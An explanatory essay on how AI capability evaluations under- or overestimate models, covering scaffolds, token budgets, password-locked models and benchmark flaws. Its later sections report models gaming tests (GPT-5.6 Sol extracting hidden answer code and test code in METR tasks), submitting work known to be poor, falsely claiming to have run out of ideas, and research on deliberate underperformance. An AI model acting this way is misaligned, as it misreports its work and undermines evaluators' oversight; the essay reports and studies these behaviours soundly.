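In chain-of-thought prompting, a user puts a few worked solutions in the prompt so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 on PaLM, a Google language model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the prompt raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter version more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computing power to train. The prompt required no training, but it made answers up to ten times longer and so more expensive to produce.

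Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned comparisons like this into a common unit. Without one, it is hard to say whether ten extra points on a math test are worth more than ten on a reading test. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an enhancement's benefit:

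CEG = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the enhanced score without the enhancement. In the PaLM example, C′/C is 540 / 62, or about 9. The true ratio could be higher, because the smaller model's score improved by more than the gap between the two models' scores.

Researchers often have no larger model that happens to match the enhanced score. They can then estimate the CEG from the rate at which scores rise with compute:

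CEG = 10^(points gained ÷ points gained per tenfold increase in compute)

If a score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds 7 points has a CEG of 10^0.7, or about 5. The same enhancement would have a CEG of about 25 on a benchmark where a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, and just over 2 where it adds 20. A high CEG can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training compute does little for that benchmark.

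Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, meaning that they improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some had a CEG above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but the cost of running the model varied much more.

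| Enhancement | Task | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | School math (GSM8K) | About 9 | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, math and questions about time | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS, a scaffold that tests code and reflects on failures | Short programming problems | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
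| A fine-tuned verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | School math (GSM8K) | Over 26 | 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | A range of benchmarks | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

LATS was one of the early scaffolds for programming. It tries several actions at each step, runs the resulting code, has the model reflect on what went wrong, and explores the most promising branches further. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Another scaffold, Parsel, has one model break a problem into functions and describe each one, and has another model write several versions of each function. It then searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of problems on a benchmark where two specialized coding models had each solved at most 14.5%.

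For their survey, Davidson and colleagues calculated the CEGs from results in other researchers' papers, and they say they don't have high confidence in the individual figures. For example, they estimated a CEG of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering benchmark by drawing a line through only two data points. For a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and chose the most common of its many answers, the same kind of line gave a CEG of 1.2 million on hard math problems, which they find implausibly large.

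The published gains probably also overstate how much these techniques help. Researchers who introduce a technique may choose benchmarks on which it does well. Toolformer had access to a translation system but was not significantly better at translation. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they repeated their estimate with more recent models.

Multiplying the CEGs together also does not give the total value of several enhancements, because an enhancement that works well alone may add little to others. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, combined six enhancements. Together they raised the share of problems solved by a one-billion-parameter model from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six lowered the score slightly when the researchers added them.

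The enhancements also differ in how much they reveal about the original model. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's explanations reveals little about what it could already do. In another experiment in the survey, small models wrote their own programming puzzles and solutions, and researchers fine-tuned them on the solutions that ran correctly. This improved the smallest model more than making it 22 times larger would have, and used about 0.04% of the original training compute. The only outside information was whether each solution ran correctly, so this is much better evidence that the model had been capable of more than it showed.

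### METR's work on GPT-4

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran its own experiments to learn how much more dangerous a model might become after an evaluation if a developer kept improving it or somebody stole its weights.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to misconfigured servers, simple cyberattacks, questions requiring web research, and rough numerical estimates. It had not used any of them in its own development work. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per task, by which point performance had leveled off.

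In the first comparison, METR gave the same basic scaffold, with tools for running commands and Python programs, to the GPT-4 base model and to later releases that OpenAI had trained further. In the second, it kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic, with an example of agent behavior in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
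| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | METR's most advanced | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points before rounding. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant, even though the work was substantial. METR rewrote the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing the web, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At every step, the agent generated eight options and took the one the reward model rated highest, which roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

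METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who had used only one of the open-source scaffolds would have underestimated GPT-4 because of the scaffold.

The 26 points from OpenAI's post-training were about as much as METR's best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. On that basis, OpenAI's post-training had a CEG of very roughly 10, and METR's 8-point gain, if it was real, had a CEG of about 2.

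The first gain may be inflated. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so a better prompt might have raised the 5% and narrowed the gap. It also included some families of tasks only after seeing a related model succeed at them, which could exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. METR compared finished releases, so it could not tell which parts of OpenAI's training drew out existing skills and which taught new ones.

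The second gain may be an underestimate. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which did not allow reinforcement learning. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations, and expected that substantial further improvement was possible. It tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. Evaluators should therefore be most wary of a low score from a model that has not had that training.

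### Do better scaffolds still help?

Companies have since built elaborate scaffolds for their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If scaffolds still mattered a great deal, these should outperform the general-purpose scaffolds that evaluators use. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this directly by measuring each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate.

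METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR then repeated each comparison on many random resamples of its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what would be expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Codex did worse, but the difference is not statistically significant.

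METR checked whether problems with its tests could explain its results. It looked for technical faults in runs where the commercial scaffolds had done badly, and rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. Earlier trials with three other models had not shown major improvements either.

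The transcripts suggest why the extra engineering did not help. People usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, it wrote a script that used most of them without printing the answers.

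This is good evidence that swapping one competent scaffold for another did little for these models on these tasks, but it doesn't show that scaffolds no longer matter. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so an evaluator who used one scaffold for both might have misjudged one of them. METR also thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could bring moderate improvements.

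Giving up early also hurt results in a different kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a prompt that would lead a smaller model to write poems that a hidden judge would score highly. It could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting poems for scoring, up to a fixed limit. Two changes together roughly doubled its final result at every limit tested. The first was a prompt stating that a near-perfect solution existed and advising the model to keep trying different ideas. The second was a scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it declared itself finished, and passed on its notes and files. For GPT-5.5, with a limit of 1,000 scores, being told that high scores were possible was enough to raise the result from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalized scale.

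Simply telling Opus 4.6 to work harder was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it claimed to have run out of useful ideas, although on average it had used less than half its budget. When it had to use 95% of the budget before it could finish, it wasted much of the remainder on large batches of poems from prompts it had already tested. A more complex scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the work among other agents, did not help at all.

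The doubling shows that an ordinary run can fall far short of what the same weights can do. But part of the gain depended on knowing that an excellent answer existed and was within reach, which people with real problems seldom know. The task was also artificial, though, as in research or engineering, the agent had to decide for itself when to stop. Default settings may hurt performance most in that decision.

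### Letting agents work longer

Some of the largest measured gains in recent models have come from simply letting them use more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also drew on AISI's earlier cybersecurity results for an overlapping set of ten models.

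Agents in the main experiment could use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When an agent's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one they learned either whether it was right or only that the scaffold had saved it, depending on the condition. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple, so their results are a lower bound on what more careful elicitation could achieve.

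AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software engineering and about 22% on math and academic questions. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report.

The gains in cybersecurity were larger still. AISI estimated the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is a slight extrapolation beyond what AISI tested.

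A token limit affects long tasks the most. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, and millions for one that would take an hour. With a limit of 2.5 million, an agent can make a full attempt at most short tasks but may run out partway through many that last several hours. The evaluator then records failures on the tasks that determine the time horizon. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

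But on the simulated networks, newer models improved performance more than larger token budgets did. In an earlier AISI study, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With the budget held at 10 million, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No change to GPT-4o's budget produced a gain close to that size.

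Some of the gains from longer runs also depend on feedback that a user might not have. An agent that is told whether each answer is right can keep trying until one is, which resembles pass@k with a perfect checker. This feedback helped most on one of the software benchmarks and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. It is more realistic in cybersecurity, where an attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked.

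Longer runs barely raised scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria. Every model's score leveled off within the usual budget. Several separate attempts raised scores more than a single long run did. Separate attempts helped least on tasks where an agent works in a persistent environment, such as a code repository.

METR found that a fourfold increase in tokens barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon, which seems to conflict with AISI's results. METR's original limit of 8 million tokens was already more than three times AISI's lower limit, which may explain part of the difference. The treatment of wrong answers may explain more. AISI's agents could learn that they had failed and try again, which gave them a reason to use a larger budget. An agent that can submit only one answer, and does so early, leaves the rest of its budget unused.

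### The historical ciphers of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people with little training in codebreaking used general-purpose AI models to read letters and other texts that had gone unsolved for centuries. These solutions would be a strong example of latent capability if older models could already have produced them, because the ciphers had been available for years and nobody had built a special model to solve them. If the ability arrived with new models, the solutions don't show what evaluators had missed in the old ones.

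Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. In October he said that AI users had cracked most of them since mid-September (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a cipher from the list, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, in six hours. Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. The model received only one image and one prompt (Tyson, *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, 2026).

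GPT-6 Astra broke an unsolved German message from the Second World War with little help, according to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026). The user only asked whether the model could break any of the unsolved messages on a website. The model picked a promising one and guessed that the text contained a repeated place name. It then wrote a simulator of the Enigma cipher machine and a software version of the machine that wartime codebreakers had used against Enigma, and found the key.

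The ability was barely latent in GPT-6 Astra, because an ordinary request was enough to bring it out. It is harder to know whether the previous generation could have done the same if asked.

The timing suggests that the gains came from the new models. The historian Benjamin Breen wrote *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) in the week in September when OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. He expected historians working with such models to make many advances, and said this had not been true even a year earlier. Walker (2026), *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on an Unseen Multi-Channel Literary Cryptography Benchmark*, is weaker evidence. This self-published working paper reports a leap in ability with GPT-5.6, which predates the autumn releases, and its test used a single novel with more than 60 hidden messages and devices.

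The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers that the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart published in 1653. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes several months of trying to get various leading models to solve an important unsolved cipher. None produced a solution that Jaff could verify. Claude Fable 5.1 then solved the Distich in 44 minutes, using 176,000 tokens.

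The solution was simple. The book contains 32 numbered requests just before the cipher. Each number in a line gives the position of a word in the corresponding request, and the first letters of those words spell out a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. Each line has exactly 32 letters, which makes a false solution very unlikely. Applying the same method to the pages of another of Urquhart's books solved all but nine letters of a second cipher, which has 285 numbers.

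Jaff is not convinced that other leading models would have failed on the Distich, because not all of them had received that cipher with the same instructions. Jaff had also encouraged Fable 5.1 to think creatively, told it to look up impressive results by models of its own family, and steered it away from the hardest problems. Jaff thinks the model's strength was noticing that this puzzle was unusually tractable. Part of the new ability may therefore have been choosing which puzzle to attempt, which a test on a single assigned cipher would not measure.

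Earlier models could solve some historical ciphers. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on encrypted postcards, most of which replaced each letter with a fixed symbol, and the models solved selected typical examples. Church pointed out that many solvable ciphers sit unattended because historians have more important problems. Once the first successes became public, more people had a reason to try, and their attempts could clear a backlog of easy puzzles even if the models had not changed.

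The new models probably brought most of the ability, though older ones could have solved some of the easier ciphers. Counting the whole wave as growth in the older models would be like crediting a new oil field's production to an older field nearby. A better test would give several earlier models the same images, prompts and budgets that worked in the autumn, using ciphers whose solutions they could not have seen in training or found online. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Repeating a run as short as Jaff's, which used 176,000 tokens, would cost very little.

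### Where large gains remain

The table lists the main measurements since 2024, including those that found no improvement.

| Model | Change | Task | Result | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | OpenAI's post-training | METR's 195 agent tasks | 5% → 30% | Not reported |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's prompts, tools and reward model | Same tasks | 30% → 38%, not significant | About twice the tokens per step |
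| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code instead of ReAct | METR's time-horizon tasks | No measurable difference | Same token limit |
| GPT-5 | Codex instead of Triframe | METR's time-horizon tasks | No significant difference | Same token limit |
| GPT-5.5 | A statement that high scores were possible | Learning a hidden judge's taste | 0.13 → 0.41 | A short addition to the prompt |
| A recent model tested by AISI | 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Short cybersecurity tasks | Time horizon of 40 minutes → 4 hours | Up to 20 times the tokens |
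| Six models tested by AISI | More tokens than usual | Medical questions | No gain from longer runs | Far more tokens |

Large gains are most likely on long tasks in which an agent can check its own work. An agent can run the code it writes or see whether an exploit succeeds, so extra time lets it find and correct its mistakes. AISI thinks this is probably why more tokens help with code, cybersecurity and mathematics but not with medical answers. There is also obvious room for improvement on tasks that need current information or a tool the model lacks, and in base models not trained as agents.

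Gains tend to be small when a well-trained model already has a working scaffold and enough time. Measured gains are also small when the benchmark is too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite with only 2.5 million tokens. More tokens could hardly raise those scores, but they might still help a great deal on harder tasks outside the suite.

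The size of the gain also depends on the model. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer models kept improving at high token budgets, while older ones improved less. Extra tokens are of little use to an agent that loses track of its plan or repeats the same mistake. As models get better at using long runs, a test with a fixed token limit can miss more of what they can do, even though each new model scores higher on it.

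## How far off are capability evaluations, and in which direction?

Capability tests usually underestimate what a skilled team could get out of a model, and they often overestimate how well the model will do ordinary work. Researchers have measured many of the individual errors, which range from a few percent to more than tenfold. Nobody has combined them into one figure, partly because the two kinds of error concern different quantities.

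### Why scores come out too low

A capable model can get a low score for ordinary reasons. It may lack a tool that a person doing the same job would have, or refuse a request that looks dangerous. It may also run out of tokens partway through a long task, as AISI's experiments with larger token limits suggest. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

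Other failures, which evaluators call spurious, have little to do with the skill under test, such as a crash in the testing software or a right answer in the wrong format. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete 137-minute tasks half the time. Without spurious failures, the figure could have been 161 minutes, or 18% longer, according to a forum comment on *tdko's Shortform*.

Finding such problems takes time, typically at least one or two weeks for the whole of the usual procedure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The evaluators first run the model on a small set of development tasks, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then make about 1,000 runs on a separate, larger set, six per task, and check whether the model cheated or ran short of tokens. An evaluator who has a model for only a few days before its release may have to report a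 score that still includes fixable failures. The developer may also supply an unfinished version, as when METR tested an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's o1 than the one the public later used.

Refusals are easier to deal with if the developer cooperates. In a chart of o1's results on agent tasks, OpenAI used the higher of the pass rates from before and after its safety measures. A model might underperform deliberately, which would make its score too low as well.

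### Tests without a ceiling

In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, the first OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. During its roughly ten days of access, a small amount of work on the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The models also seemed to reason and plan well, even in runs that failed.

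The tests have often been too easy for more recent models. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the relationship between a model's success rate and the time a human expert needs for each task. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR can't locate that point well without tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to guess how long those would take a person. David Rein, also of METR, wrote of the results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI). METR now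 warns that its suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much an estimate from a saturated test depends on assumptions about tasks that nobody ran. The test measured how well Astra does when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra solved nearly everything in the suite, and the standard calculation gave a horizon of 7.2 hours. When the researchers added three hypothetical sets of problems that would take people 32, 64 and 128 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of them, the estimate fell to 60 minutes. With only the 32-hour set added, it was 1.6 hours. The researchers' own rough judgment was 15 to 40 minutes.

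Harder tests would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that take 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist labor and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. The essay predicts that if progress continues at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

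Evaluators have therefore turned to other evidence. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a high level of research ability in earlier models, so the company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no. METR based its upper bound for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on experience with earlier systems and on the trend in time horizons, looking six months ahead. This method is reasonable while progress stays close to the trend, but it gives little protection if a model departs sharply from it.

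The title of METR's latest update describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure." In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence about public models and AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

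### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Evaluators rarely know how much ability their methods have missed. To avoid this problem, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models, so they knew what a perfect method would recover.

Researchers trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned to copy the poor answers of Pythia, a model with 1 billion parameters. An evaluator without the password would see only the poor answers. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

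They did this for four main tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), solving competition math problems (12,500), explaining what is wrong with a piece of code (3,726), and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (15,439). For code and math, the fine-tuning examples came from GPT-4.

*The Elicitation Game* used both the ordinary lock and a harder one based on circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts the internal processing a model would need to give a good answer. The researchers compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal signals while it runs.

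| Study | Hidden ability | Method | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Code and math | Fine-tuning on good examples | Nearly all, and often most of it from a single example |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Nearly all, but only after a few hundred examples |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Explaining faulty code | Fine-tuning on reference explanations | Well short of the full ability |
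| Greenblatt and colleagues | Code and explaining faulty code | RL | Most |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Math | RL, starting from very poor answers | Much less |
| *The Elicitation Game* | Multiple-choice questions | Prompting | Recovered, with either lock |
| *The Elicitation Game* | Multiple-choice questions | Activation steering | Not recovered |
| *The Elicitation Game* | Code, with the harder lock | Prompting, steering and fine-tuning | Only fine-tuning worked |

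The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but stayed below their real ability, however many examples the researchers used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

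Examples from one subject often restored hidden abilities in others. In a model with hidden abilities in both code and math, examples of one restored much of the other, and this sometimes worked even when each subject had its own password. Examples from subjects where the researchers had hidden no ability were not very effective.

RL failed when the model's visible answers were too poor. Pythia is very bad at math, so a model imitating it almost never produced a correct solution that training could reward. Qu's experiments with combined skills, described earlier, stalled for the same reason.

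Abilities hidden in this way probably don't resemble those that models fail to show naturally. A password lock is a simple rule for when to answer well, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained each model to do the task well before they hid the ability, so good answers may have been easier to elicit than usual. And because the weak answers were imitations of good ones, they were probably a better starting point for RL than a natural failure would be.

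One experiment partly addressed this concern by training small models from scratch with the lock already in place. Recovering the hidden ability took two to four times as much data as in models locked afterward, though the total was still small. The harder lock in *The Elicitation Game* suggests more caution, because prompting recovered far less than the full coding ability. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible and reports signs that combining methods helps.

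These experiments are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers planted, an evaluator should not trust it to find a natural one. A method that passes may still miss natural abilities. Even a perfect result shows only that the method can recover an ability up to a level the researchers already knew about.

### When elicitation supports an upper bound

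Redwood Research distinguishes two reasons why a model might do more after a test than during it. People may elicit more of the model's capabilities than the evaluators did, or situations that arise in use may elicit capabilities that the test did not.

For the first, the evaluators need a team that is better at using the model than the people the team stands in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try. The argument holds only while the available methods stay the same. Once anyone can download a model, outsiders can apply methods invented after the tests, and no team can stand in for the whole research community. A developer that keeps the model on its own secure servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results become worrying.

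For the second, developers can fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one and see how well it then does on the test. Redwood argues that the result can serve as an upper bound if three conditions hold:

- The model underperforms on the training tasks in the same way that it underperforms on the test.
- The training signal penalizes that underperformance.
- Training then removes it.

The first condition often fails because there are too few tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a weakness that affects only one of the other five will never come up in training. But if the developer makes the training tasks more like the test, the model may learn the skill from them. The earlier problem of telling whether training recovered a skill or taught it therefore limits upper bounds too.

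The second condition fails when the people providing examples or grades can't recognize the model's best work. This may happen well before a model surpasses people overall, because its best approach may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training an agent to work like the experts could make it perform worse.

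The third can fail when examples are expensive and a handful is not enough. A small remaining weakness can also matter if the danger comes from rare successes across many attempts. Some abilities may develop only during long use, for instance if a model keeps learning over a month on the job, and a short training run may be unable to reproduce them.

Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". An upper bound is most credible when the model is on secure servers and the skill being tested has many practice tasks and reliable scoring. In most other cases, a published score is better treated as a lower bound on what the model can do.

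### Do benchmarks miss 82% of performance?

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) claim in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. Most of the team works at Martian, which sells software for choosing among models. The team ran each of 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, then calculated the score someone could get by always picking the right model or the right answer.

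| Way of choosing | Average score | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| The best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | $0.17 |
| The model with the best chance on each question | 88.8% | $0.08 |
| One answer from every model, with a perfect judge | 91.7% | $0.93 |
| Ten answers from every model, with a perfect judge | 95.2% | $9.34 |

The 82% is the average share of the best single model's errors that the last method removed across the benchmarks. The average score rose by only 12.8 points, so the single models already achieved about 87% of the last method's score. Averaging the reductions also gives a lot of weight to benchmarks on which models rarely fail. On one set of Python problems, the score rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% reduction. On Terminal-Bench, it rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, a far larger gain that counts as only 56%.

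The last method also costs about 55 times as much per question as the best single model, not counting the judge, which Fowler and colleagues assume is free and never wrong. Much of the method's score comes from this perfect judge. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, if 21 people guessed blindly, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and the judge would pick a correct answer. The calculated score of 100% on this test therefore shows very little about what the models know.

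No practical method is likely to reach the 95.2% in general. Where software can check answers, as a good set of tests can for code, someone willing to pay for 210 attempts could get fairly close. Fowler and colleagues expect that asking the models one at a time and stopping at the first correct answer would cost much less. For medical calculations or factual questions, a judge that always recognized the right answer would in effect be able to answer the question itself.

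To reach 88.8%, a router needs no judge but must know in advance how likely each model is to succeed on each question. A real router has to guess this from the question. Fowler and colleagues calculate that choosing the right model every time could match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. RouteLLM, an earlier router that people can use, cut costs by up to half. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap gives some idea of how far real routers may fall short of perfect choice. Fowler and colleagues say that their frontier is not a deployment strategy, although elsewhere they call its gains achievable today.

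The ceiling is for a group of 21 models, so even reaching it wouldn't show how much latent capability any one of them had. Similarly, the combined output of 21 oil fields doesn't show that engineers underestimated the best one.

Fowler and colleagues calculate the 88.8% with a correction for a selection effect that applies much more widely. If 21 models each have a 50% chance on a question and answer it ten times, the luckiest will be right nearly eight times on average, although none is better than the others. Reporting the top model's score therefore overstates how well it will do next time. Capen and colleagues described this effect in oil lease auctions in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* in 1971. The company that wins a lease is often the one that most overestimated the oil.

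The same thing can happen to an evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best result. METR uses separate development and test tasks, which guards against this because a prompt that did well on the development tasks only by chance should lose its advantage on the test tasks.

### Why scores come out too high

A model may have seen a test question during training and remember the answer. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) lists such leaks among the reasons good benchmark results may not carry over to business use. It cites a benchmark built to keep its questions out of training data, on which leading models answered 10% of questions correctly and human experts 90%. The gap does not measure the effect of leaks, because the questions may also have been unusually hard for models. A better test would compare scores on leaked questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty.

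*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* also criticizes benchmarks that ignore how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. On METR's tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks with mixed results, one successful run would have been a poor predictor of the next run's result.

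Flawed questions, by contrast, have mostly made models look less capable than they are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) manually checked the errors that models had made on older benchmarks. On most of these benchmarks, wrong answer keys or bad questions caused most of the apparent errors, up to 93%. If a model scores 95% and four-fifths of its errors are really errors in the test, its corrected score is 99%. After the cleanup, the leading models of the time still made some genuine mistakes on simple tasks.

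Cheating has caused the largest documented uncertainty about a single model. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

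| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting the attempts as successes inflates the result, because the model didn't do the work. But counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

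A model can also pass an automatic test without producing usable work. Code that passes every test may still duplicate something the project already has, or be so hard to follow that its maintainers would reject it. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Its November update included tasks that require this kind of judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers assessed new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful.

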